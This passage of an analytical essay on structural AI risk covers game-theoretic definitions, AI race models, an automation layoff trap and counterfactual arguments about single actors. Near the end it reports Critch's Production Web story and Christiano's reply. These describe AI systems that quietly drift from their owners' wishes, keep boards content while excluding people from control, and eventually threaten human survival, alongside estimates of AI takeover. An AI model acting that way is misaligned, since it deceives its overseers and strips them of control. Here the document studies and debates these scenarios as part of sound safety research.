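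These conditions describe a trap well, but they leave out technology, so they cannot show how an invention creates one. Dasdan's requirement that each party gain by seeking advantage whatever the others do is also too strong. It excludes the crisis at 3.8 and arguably two of his own examples. He says that in a bank run each depositor gains by withdrawing if others might withdraw, which is the logic of a stag hunt. He also credits Jervis with the view that each state gains by arming whatever the others do, but Jervis opens his article with the stag hunt. Dasdan claims to prove that the bad result could not be the only equilibrium without this requirement. The crisis with one detector is a counterexample, because war is the only equilibrium even though the state without the detector does better by striking only if the other strikes.

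A definition closer to the 2019 argument must separate what people want from what their actions bring about. Let *t* be the state of the technology and *s* a list of each player's choice. Let *c*(*s*, *t*) be the consequences of those choices, and *v*ᵢ the value player *i* puts on consequences. Player *i*'s payoff is then *u*ᵢ(*s*, *t*) = *v*ᵢ(*c*(*s*, *t*)). Motives are in *v*, and technology appears only in *c*. In the crisis game, a detector changes how many missiles come back after a strike but not how much a government minds losing a city.

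What follows is a reconstruction from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's prose, and they might not accept every clause. A technology that moves from *t*₀ to *t*₁ creates a structural risk of the outcome *s*\* when:

1. The change alters the consequences *c*, and so some players' payoffs, while every *v*ᵢ stays the same.
2. No *v*ᵢ rises merely because another player is hurt.
3. Each choice in *s*\* is a best response to the others at *t*₁, so that *u*ᵢ(*s*\*, *t*₁) is at least as high as player *i* could get by changing only its own choice.
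4. Some other feasible set of choices *s*° is better for everyone at *t*₁, so that *u*ᵢ(*s*°, *t*₁) > *u*ᵢ(*s*\*, *t*₁) for every player.
5. The change makes *s*\* likelier, by turning it into an equilibrium, by destroying a better equilibrium, or by lowering the amount of suspicion it takes to reach it.

The clause about hurting others excludes less than it may seem to. It rules out a government that enjoys its rival's suffering, but not one that destroys its rival's missiles to protect itself. Such a strike is still deliberate violence, and whether its harm counts as "unintended" depends on whether intending the strike as a means is enough to make the harm intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe seem to need the permissive reading, because otherwise a pre-emptive attack involving AI would simply be misuse.

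The clause about suspicion covers the stag hunt. War was already an equilibrium at *a* = 3, and peace was still one at *a* = 3.8, so the increase only meant that less fear was enough to cause war. A stricter definition could drop this clause and count only cases like *a* = 5, but it would exclude the fearful, peace-loving states that the argument was about.

The list omits Dasdan's condition about enforcement because the third clause already assumes it. If the two states could sign a contract that a court would enforce, each could safely give up its best response.

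### Worse than what?

The fourth clause compares the outcome with what the players could have now that the technology exists. People often compare it with life before the technology instead. The two comparisons can give different results, but at *a* = 5 they give the same result if the states used to keep the peace, because each state gets 1, could have 4, and used to have 4.

Suppose that the same advance in AI that raises *a* to 5 also brings cheaper medicine and better harvests, worth 5 to each state whatever it does about its forces. War now gives each state 6, and peace would give each 9. They still strike, because striking is still better whatever the other does. Both are better off than before the advance, when peace was worth 4, but each gets 3 points less than it would get from peace now. Someone who looks only at the trend over time will see progress and miss this loss.

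Dasdan's case about working hours has this form. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted a working week of 15 hours. Dasdan notes that productivity has risen about eightfold since then, yet people still work roughly twice the hours Keynes predicted. They are much richer than their great-grandparents, but Dasdan argues that competition between firms keeps them from an even better outcome with more leisure. If people do not want the extra leisure more than the extra goods, the present outcome is not inferior to the alternative, and the definition does not apply.

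The comparisons can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose that a new detector leaves *a* low, at 3, but makes each state lose 1 by hiding its missiles. Both still hold, and each now gets 3 instead of 4. Both are worse off than before the detector, but no other combination of Hold and Strike would be better for both, so by the definition nothing is wrong. That would change only if the states had a further choice, such as not building detectors. The result therefore depends on which outcomes count as "feasible". Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite treaties that limited a technology, and if such a treaty is possible, the states can return to the outcome they had before the technology. Otherwise the loss may still be real, but the states cannot recover it by cooperating.

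### Where the definition breaks

One more change to the game makes war better than peace for one side. If *a* is 5 for both states and the stronger one gets 4.5 from a mutual war instead of 1, both still strike. The weaker state ends up 3 points worse off than in peace, but the stronger state is half a point better off and would not agree to go back. War is no longer Pareto-inferior, because no other feasible outcome is better for one state without being worse for the other, so the definition leaves this case out. The same is true of monopoly, one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own examples, because the company that takes over a market doesn't want the old market back.

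One could add up the payoffs instead, as *Institutional AI (2026)* does when it compares the equilibrium with a "social optimum", the set of choices with the highest total payoff. The lopsided war then counts as a failure, since its total is 5.5 and the total for peace is 8. But adding payoffs means deciding how much one player's gain is worth against another's loss, a judgment that the Pareto comparison avoids. And if *a* were 9, the highest total in the crisis game would come from one state's surprise attack on a rival that was holding, which few people would call an optimum unless the winner could somehow compensate the loser.

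The same problem arises, less visibly, when the people harmed are not players in the game. The crisis game includes payoffs for two governments but not for a neighbouring country downwind of the explosions. Similarly, if AI makes personal data more profitable to sell, every data broker may be content with the result while the people described in the data are harmed, which economists call an externality. Adding those people to the model as players with no choices to make would account for the harm to them, but the brokers would still prefer things as they are, so this would be another case with winners.

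Where there are several equilibria, we can use the definition to identify the bad one but not to predict whether it will happen. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a rule for predicting this, called risk dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is less risky to aim for when each player is unsure what the other will do. In the crisis game, the two equilibria are equally risky at *a* = 3. Below that value peace is less risky, and above it war is. *Architectural innovation (2012)* applies the rule to engineering and finds that an inferior established technology will usually survive, because its users know what they will get from it even if nobody else switches. The rule is a plausible guess about how strangers will act. Two governments with a hotline and forty years of restraint might stay at peace well above 3, while two that had never spoken might go to war at 2.

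Another limitation is that the game compares two moments, so it handles a sudden advance better than a slow one. It still shows one risk of gradual change. With a standing doubt of one in five, the switch from holding to striking comes at *a* = 3.75, so an arms-control official who watched *a* rise slowly for years would see no change in behaviour until it passed that point.

But sometimes the people change as well as the payoffs. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development (2026)* draws on three past technological disasters to argue that organisations building AI may drift toward failure through their ordinary internal dynamics, without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety procedure. The evidence is historical analogy, which makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how far any AI company has drifted. If the argument is right, the definition excludes this kind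 of harm, because it requires *v* to stay fixed, and a team that has come to regard a worrying test result as normal has changed how it values consequences. The "culture" in Shah and colleagues' phrase is probably harm of this sort.

Finally, the definition assumes that players choose their best response, and real players often don't. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the players did not settle into the constant defection that the equilibrium required. John Nash replied that this was weak evidence about a game played once, because over a hundred rounds players can reward and punish each other. His point applies with some force to a nuclear strike, because there might be no later round.

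Sometimes nobody calculates, and the result is much the same. In evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, members of a population keep behaving as they do, and those with higher payoffs multiply faster. A manager who never considers cutting back on safety testing may lose customers to one who habitually tests less, and after a few years only firms that test less may be left. "Best response" can then mean whatever behaviour survives, and most of the definition still works.

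*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* lists such selection pressures among its seven risk factors, which it treats as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. Another of the factors, the feedback loops that arise when systems adapt to one another, is harder to fit into a definition built on equilibria. One of the paper's cases is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered in well under an hour. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales faster than people could follow, and the market need not have been in equilibrium at any point during the fall.

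## Models of AI races and automation in which everyone loses

Researchers have used games like the nuclear crisis game to study companies or states racing to build very powerful AI systems, and companies replacing workers with AI software. In both cases, as in the nuclear crisis, every player can end up with less than it could have had.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model that shaped many later ones, describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works,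 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is the level of enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. The price is that a disaster becomes likelier by ε in the one case in *n* in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

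*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

as long as *μ* is less than *en*. Otherwise the teams take every precaution. With two teams and *μ* = *e* = 1, each chooses *s* = ½, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the figure is 80%. If the two teams minded each other's success only half as much, they would take full precautions.

Nobody gains from the cuts. If two teams both choose *s* = ½, each has an even chance of winning and expects ½ × ½ = ¼. If both had chosen *s* = 1, each would have had the same chance of winning but expected ½.

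Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If each team knows how capable both are, the probability of disaster in this example rises from one half to two thirds. The stronger team always wins, but the narrower its lead, the less cautious it can be without falling behind.

### A prize with negative value

The 2013 model has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds the AI, so it cannot show when the racers would have been better off if nobody had built it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival.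 When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race.

The 2013 formula roughly shows how a critical number can arise. Suppose a world without AGI is worth 0.3 on the earlier scale, and *μ* and *e* are still 1. The winner's AI works with probability ½ if there are two teams, ⅓ if there are three and ¼ if there are four. With four teams, even the winner expects ¼, less than the 0.3 it would have had if nobody had built AGI. A team that dropped out would still face any disaster the others caused and would gain nothing from their success, so it keeps going. Dziuda gave the same reason in an article about the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. She said firms race because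 other firms are racing, and since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, they may as well hope to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to a slower, safer course. A simpler game than theirs, with invented numbers, shows one way this can work. Let AGI be worth 10 to the firm that gets there first and nothing to the other, and let doom cost both of them 10. A reckless winner brings doom 60% of the time and a careful one 30%. A careful firm beats a reckless one only one time in ten, while two firms of the same kind have even chances. If nobody builds AGI, both get 0. The expected payoffs are:

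| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | −5 |
| Reckless | −2.1 | −4 |

When both firms are reckless, winning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. Each firm stays in the race because it expects −4 by racing and would get −6 from its rival's recklessness if it withdrew. If one firm commits to being careful and its rival believes it, the rival would get −3 rather than −6 by losing, so it has less reason to hurry and does better by being careful too. Each firm's expected payoff then rises from −4 to 0.5.

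The commitment has to be believable, because a firm that is careful against a reckless rival gets the worst payoff in the table. But with these numbers, the rival prefers to be careful unless it thinks the other firm is more than about 72% likely to break its commitment and be reckless.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses once the number of firms passes the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, giving them more to spend can improve safety, because they can pay for precautions as well as progress. Limits on computing power, a popular proposal, could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Mergers can also help in the model, as can a publicly funded project that puts safety first and so encourages private firms to be more cautious.

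### Ruin that both sides share

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when one of two rival states will deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the state that deploys first (the leader) keeps a share 1 − *S* and the follower gets *S*. With probability 1 − *π* it is unsafe, and each state suffers a loss of *D*. The leader's payoff *L* and the follower's payoff *F* are

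*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The term for ruin is the same in both. A state that compares leading with following can cross it out, so leading is better as soon as *V* exceeds

*V*ₚ = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

which does not contain *D*. A state that deployed only when it expected to gain would wait for the higher value

*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*).

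Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states inside it deploy although they expect to lose by it.

Let *I* = 1, *π* = ½, *S* = 0 and *D* = 10. Then *V*ₚ is 2 and *V*ₛ is 12. If AGI is worth 6, the leader expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and the follower expects −5, so each state would rather lead. If ruin becomes twice as bad (*D* = 20), the payoffs fall to −8 and −10, but leading is still better by 2, so neither state becomes more careful. The suicide region, which ran from 2 to 12, now runs from 2 to 22.

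Fear of disaster can even make a state deploy sooner. Suppose that a state in this example thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. The value at which it will deploy falls from 2 to 1 when *D* is 10, and from 2 to 0 when *D* is 20. A state that fears a catastrophe more is then more willing to deploy first, because it thinks its rival's AGI is more likely to cause one. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium".

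Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, where the value needed to justify a first strike does rise with the cost of war. But his formula for that value is the same as the formula for *V*ₛ with *S* = 0. The two cases differ because he assumes that a state that holds back gets peace in the nuclear case but sees its rival deploy in the AGI race. He defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way and that the loser could not retaliate. The inability to retaliate explains why losing would be so bad, but it does not show that the rival will deploy if it too can see that deploying is a losing bet. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the assumption, arguing that deterrence and cooperation can affect whether an opponent races, and that racing is in nobody's interest, even the likely winner's.

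Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would do little to slow the race, because it raises *D* for both sides. His equations give a reason to doubt this, because an accident would probably also change people's estimate of *π*, which does not cancel. If both states came to think that an AGI deployed now had only a 10% chance of being safe, *V*ₚ in the example would rise from 2 to 10, and neither would deploy an AGI worth 6.

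He proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. For the state to make the same choice as a planner who counted both states' losses, the deposit would have to be 2*D*, or 20 in the example. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the deposit mainly for smaller disasters. The other remedy is to share the prize. With the same numbers, the follower would have to receive about 45% of the value of a safe AGI.

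### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose Tan's model also allowed an outcome in which neither state deploys, with a payoff of 0, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of leading. When AGI is worth 6, a state gets 0 if both wait, −3 if it deploys alone, −4 if both rush and −5 if only its rival deploys, which makes the race a stag hunt. When AGI is worth 14, deploying alone yields 1, which is better than the 0 from both waiting, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens at *V*ₛ, the top of the suicide region, so the race is a stag hunt throughout that region.

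*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 on the online forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. If nobody builds superintelligent AI, both sides get 0. Winning the race with a safe system is worth *W*, losing to one costs *W*, and doom costs both sides *D*. Let *q* be the probability that the winner loses control of its system. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only if

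*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post, by a philosophy teacher, responds to commentators who think an agreement to stop is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, claimed that deterrence could work only if the probability of doom were well over 50%. By the formula, the threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The post concludes that verification would be the hard part of a treaty.

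Readers of the post reasonably objected that a leader might value victory as much as he fears doom, for example if he expects AI to save him from ageing. The two sides may also disagree about *q*. Suppose both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts *q* at 20% and the other at 5%. The optimist expects 0.95*W* − 0.45*W* = 0.5*W* from building alone, so it will build whatever its rival does. The pessimist knows this and will build too. One confident government is therefore enough to destroy the peaceful equilibrium, just as one detector was in the crisis game.

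A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND has a similar result. Tan reports that in their model cooperation becomes stable once the danger of a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. They nonetheless judged that current incentives favour acceleration.

Tan considers a race that has already started, and such a race also need not go on forever. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each improve their technology until they choose to stop, after which they cannot restart. Better technology raises a firm's profits, lowers its rival's, and increases the risk of a disaster that wipes out both. Roughly, another month of work is worthwhile for a firm if the percentage it adds to future profits exceeds the percentage chance of disaster it brings. If a month adds 3% to profits and carries a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the gain falls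 below the risk, the firm would stop if its rival were not advancing.

If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop by that point at the latest, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival, now alone, will see this and stop too. But if news of a stop travels very slowly, racing until disaster strikes is also an equilibrium, because a firm that stops gains nothing from a rival that has not noticed. The same outcome is possible if each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, and it is the only equilibrium if this suspicion is strong enough. Faster news can even do harm for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

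Teams in Fudenberg and Koh's model can learn whether a rival has stopped, whereas teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues can learn how close their rivals are, which tempts a team with a narrow lead to cut corners. An inspection regime might reveal both. Tan expects such a regime to calm the early part of a race but set off a sprint near the end, when a trailing team discovers that its rival is about to finish.

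None of these models shows that a real race is a trap. Tan's diagram places the present contest between the United States and China inside the suicide region, but he does not estimate *V*, *π* or *D* from data. He also uses the model to explain the two countries' haste, but they could be just as hasty if both governments thought AGI was likely to be safe. In the earlier example, a state that puts *π* at 95% expects to gain by deploying any AGI worth more than about 1.6. Telling the two explanations apart would take evidence about what the racers believe and whether they would stop if their rivals did.

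### Layoffs that shrink everyone's market

A similar trap can arise without any catastrophe. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) considers an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose the industry has four identical firms, a worker costs $100 a day, AI can do the same job for $40, and workers spend 80% of their pay on the industry's products. A firm that replaces one worker saves $60 a day. If the worker finds no other income, the industry loses $80 a day in sales, but the four firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $20 and gains $40 a day overall.

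That calculation is the same whatever the other firms do. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves $60 a day but loses $80 in sales, leaving it $20 worse off than if none had. Four people also lose their pay. A firm that held back alone would do even worse, because it would lose $60 in sales to the others' layoffs and save nothing. This version is a true prisoner's dilemma, so assurances among the firms would not help.

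In general, let *s* be the saving per job, *N* the number of firms, and ℓ the spending the industry loses with each job. A firm bears only ℓ/*N* of that loss, so it automates whenever *N* is greater than ℓ/*s*. In the example, ℓ/*s* is 80/60, or about 1.3, so two competitors are enough for layoffs to begin. A monopolist would bear the full $80 loss and keep its workers. More competition makes the problem worse, as it did in the race models.

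In the full model, displaced workers recover some of their income from new jobs or benefits, and some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose workers recover half their pay, which cuts the lost spending to $40 a job, and the daily cost of automating a job rises evenly from nothing for the easiest to $100 for the hardest. Each firm saves $60 a job before that cost and bears $10 of the lost sales, so it automates every job that costs less than $50 to automate, which is half of them. If the firms acted together, they would count the whole $40 and automate only the fifth of jobs that cost less than $20.

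Compared with automating nothing, automating a fifth of jobs would raise each firm's daily profit by $2 per job in the original workforce, while automating half lowers it by $2.50 per job.

### Which remedies work in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested how well six policies close this gap between what each firm does and what would be best for the firms jointly. The table applies their formulas to the four-firm example.

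| Policy | Jobs that firms automate | Level that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Universal basic income | 50% | 20% |
| Tax on profits | 50% | 20% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 46% | 20% |
| Three of the four firms agree on restraint | 30% (the fourth firm: 50%) | 20% |
| Workers recover three quarters of lost pay | 55% | 40% |
| Tax of $30 a day on each automated job | 20% | 20% |

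A universal basic income protects people's living standards, but it adds the same amount to sales however many jobs a firm automates, so it gives no firm a reason to automate less. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of the savings from automation and of the lost sales, so the most profitable level of automation doesn't change. Sharing profits with workers returns some money to the industry as sales, but firms would still automate 35% of jobs even if workers received all the profit. A firm wouldn't share profits voluntarily, because only 20 cents of each dollar it gave away would come back to it.

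Retraining or better benefits narrow the gap differently, by helping workers recover more of their lost pay. Automation then reduces sales less, so more of it is worthwhile. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 15 even though the firms automate more jobs than before.

An agreement among the firms fails because each member would gain by leaving it, and rivals cannot easily check how much work a firm has automated. The tax works because it equals the loss that a firm's decision imposes on its three rivals, $10 each. A government would have to find out how many jobs each firm had automated to collect the tax, and firms might move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think governments could use procurement and payroll records to measure automation, and suggest that countries would need to coordinate.

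### Where the missing money goes

The weakest part of the argument is its account of demand. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, so any dollar that moves from a worker to an owner is lost to the industry as sales. In an extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption. If owners spent 30% of their profits in the industry, the firms in the example would automate 47% of jobs, still far above 20%. The model also leaves out the companies that sell AI. The $40 a day that a firm pays for software is somebody's income, and some of it would presumably return to the industry as spending.

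The claim that everyone loses also covers only workers and the firms' owners. In the basic model, the industry makes the same quantity of goods however much it automates, and when spending falls, prices drop until everything sells. Customers whose income comes from elsewhere can then buy more for the same money. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider AI that produces more than a person could, they find that better AI widens the gap, because each firm automates further, hoping to take customers from the others, and those gains cancel out. But they concede that their measure of welfare leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods.

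Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that their simplifications mostly understate the problem. In an economy with many industries, for example, layoffs in one would also reduce sales in the others. But spending by owners and AI suppliers would also spread to other industries, and a one-industry model cannot show which effect is larger. The result reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. Automation then raises spending, but each firm receives only part of the benefit, so firms automate too little. They consider this less likely, because in past episodes displaced workers suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

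They describe their result as a structural vulnerability and do not claim that the economy is already in the trap. They say that falling profits in an industry that is laying off large numbers of workers would be evidence of it. They would look first at industries with many small competitors and very capable AI, such as customer support, and they accept that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough for the pattern to appear. Falling profits alone would not prove that an industry is in the trap, because competing firms that all cut their costs may pass the savings on to customers.

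## Would the harm have happened if one actor had behaved differently?

In the layoffs model, one firm's restraint does nothing to stop its rivals' layoffs. Real companies and governments may be more responsive to one another. If that means one actor could have prevented a harm, it would be enough to find that actor and change its behaviour, as people who think in terms of misuse and accidents already recommend.

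### A level of risk and a particular harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume without argument that in many situations one agent's behavior makes little difference to the risk. From this they conclude that unilateral action cannot deal with many significant risks from AI.

Six years later, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the assumption part of their definition of structural risks. These are harms that arise from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change in one person or system would have prevented.

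A change in one actor's behaviour can prevent a particular harm while barely changing the level of risk. Suppose a hiker sets off an avalanche at noon. If she had stayed at home, that avalanche would not have happened, but someone else might have started one at two o'clock. The risk for the day was nearly the same with or without her. Whether she could have prevented the harm and whether she changed the risk have the same answer only if preventing the harm means preventing any similar harm within some period. That answer may depend on whether the period is an hour or a season.

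The definition also has a gap, because it includes organisations among the possible causes but only a person and a system in its list of single changes that would not have helped. A harm might therefore count as structural if no individual employee could have stopped it, even if the company's board could have averted it by cancelling a product. Shah and colleagues presumably didn't intend this, so it makes sense to read "one person" as "one decision-maker".

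On its own, the counterfactual test also counts some plain cases of misuse as structural. If ten criminals plan an attack that nine could carry out, persuading one to stay at home would not prevent it. The phrase about multi-agent dynamics doesn't clearly exclude this case. Shah and colleagues can accept such overlaps because they sort risks by the kind of remedy that helps and say that their four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

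They leave structural risks out of the rest of their paper because these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can hardly create alone. But they think technical work can still help. For example, if developers learn to train a model reliably toward any chosen target, regulators can require models to meet standards too fuzzy to write down as exact rules.

### Twenty hikers and three

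Harm can remain almost as likely when one actor behaves differently. If *n* hikers cross a slope and each independently has a probability *p* of starting an avalanche, the chance of at least one avalanche is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With twenty hikers and a 10% chance each, that is 87.8%. If one hiker stays at home, it falls to 86.5%.

The difference, 1.4 percentage points before rounding, is the chance that this hiker would have started an avalanche and none of the other nineteen would have, which is the only case where one person's restraint helps. A gentler slope that cut each hiker's chance to 1% would reduce the total to 18.2%. A warden would have to turn back eighteen of the twenty hikers to get about the same result.

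| Hikers | Risk of an avalanche | Risk if one stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty, 10% each | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| Twenty, 1% each | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| Three, 10% each | 27.1% | 19.0% |
| Three, 90% each | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Three: one at 50%, two at 5% | 54.9% | 9.8% without the reckless one, 52.5% without a careful one |

With three hikers at 10% each, one person's decision removes almost a third of the risk, so the claim is much weaker when there are few actors. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so their situation seems closer to that of the three hikers than the twenty. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows the same pattern. In its simplest case, going from four teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 67%, while going from two to one lowers it from 50% to zero.

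But having few actors does not guarantee that one actor's choice will matter much. If each of three hikers is 90% likely to start an avalanche, one of them staying home barely changes the chance of an avalanche. If the actors differ, it also matters a great deal which one holds back. In the last row of the table, a safety campaign that persuaded one of the careful hikers to stay home would reduce the risk very little.

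The arithmetic also assumes that the hikers don't react to one another, but competing companies do. Suppose one of the three hikers stays at home and the other two, with the slope to themselves, take more chances. If the risk from each rises from 10% to 14.6%, the total risk is 27.1% again and the first hiker's restraint has achieved nothing. If it rises to 20% each, the total is 36%, and everyone would have been safer if she had come along. If her example instead makes the others more careful and the risk from each falls to 5%, the total is under 10%. We therefore need to know how a company's rivals would react to judge the effect of its restraint.

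### Walkers on the way to a restaurant

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a process that corrects for the loss of any one participant. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also "agent-agnostic" because the group arrives no matter who is leading at any given time. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, commented online as tkgilbert that roles explain more than particular agents do in such cases. To understand a market failure of this kind, he would look at whether the market has monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulator before looking at what any one firm did.

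*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this as essentially the avalanche argument, but in that argument nobody takes the place of a hiker who stays at home. When a company withdraws from a profitable market, its rivals can pick up its customers and staff. If people were queuing to cross the slope, and the next in line replaced anyone who dropped out, the risk from three hikers would stay at 27.1% however many individuals changed their minds. For frontier AI, the number of companies therefore matters less than how quickly the others could replace one that withdrew. Critch calls whatever keeps a process on course its "control loop", and remarks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't say much about such loops.

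Critch illustrates the idea with a story he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt AI software that manages their business, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. People get plenty of cheap goods and have no obvious legal harm to complain about. By the time they realise the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The machines eventually use up resources such as drinking water and farmland.

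Critch then changes who does what. In one version the software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because the competitive pressure to produce hasn't changed. He counts companies' "racing to the bottom" on safety standards as another such process, since any company that keeps its standards falls behind.

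These stories explain the concept well but are weak evidence for it, because one person wrote every version and chose the endings. A reader who admired the post commented that it assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist the changes.

Critch thinks this way of describing events is compatible with the usual one. One can say that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part, or that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. He compares the two descriptions to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. Describing the agents suggests giving each of them strong preferences against human extinction, while describing the pressure suggests easing it, and he thinks both are probably necessary. He adds that it can be easier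 to redirect a whole group than to hold back one member. For example, a person who doesn't want to go to the group's chosen restaurant may do better by proposing another one to everybody than by trying to slip away.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that better cooperation would help with almost any risk, but thought Critch had misidentified the cause of the disaster. In his view, the stories depend on AI systems that don't do what their owners want. If a company's AI chief executive served its shareholders, it could automate, trade and invest as hard as any rival and still spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. He also asked why such an AI wouldn't explain the danger to the board if it saw a catastrophe coming.

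Christiano also doubted that ruthless companies would gain much by ignoring human needs. He estimated that if people and firms save 99% of their income on average, an investor who saves only 95% would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

Critch replied that the board itself gives control away. At first the AI checks its decisions with the directors, but the meetings slow the company down. The directors then tell the AI to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards cannot reach an agreement. Christiano answered that it is a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners content from one decision to the next while drifting ever further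 from what they want.

This disagreement is partly about words, since Critch describes alignment as a matter of degree and Christiano calls the drifting system simply misaligned. Shortly afterwards Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he acknowledged was similar to Critch's in many ways. Neither thought that one company could avert the disaster by fixing its own system, and both proposed remedies that would ease the pressure on every company. Christiano wanted better alignment methods, which all companies could use and which would reduce the temptation to trade control for speed. Critch expected companies to pay for much of that work anyway, and wanted new researchers to study how companies and governments could reach agreements.

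Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, raised a stronger objection in the same discussion to the claim that no single actor matters. He noted that in 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had economies worth over $40 trillion and China's was worth over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, and that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. A handful of governments could therefore force companies to slow down, since they were few enough to bargain and rich enough to pay for precautions and still stay ahead of everyone else. He thought they would do so if honest AI advisers told their leaders that the alternative was their own deaths, though he allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks.

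Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single AI power would take over the world. Both figures are personal judgments.

### Anthropic's pause

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a version of the counterfactual claim to justify changing its rules. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The third version replaced this with weaker and more conditional promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*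 quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

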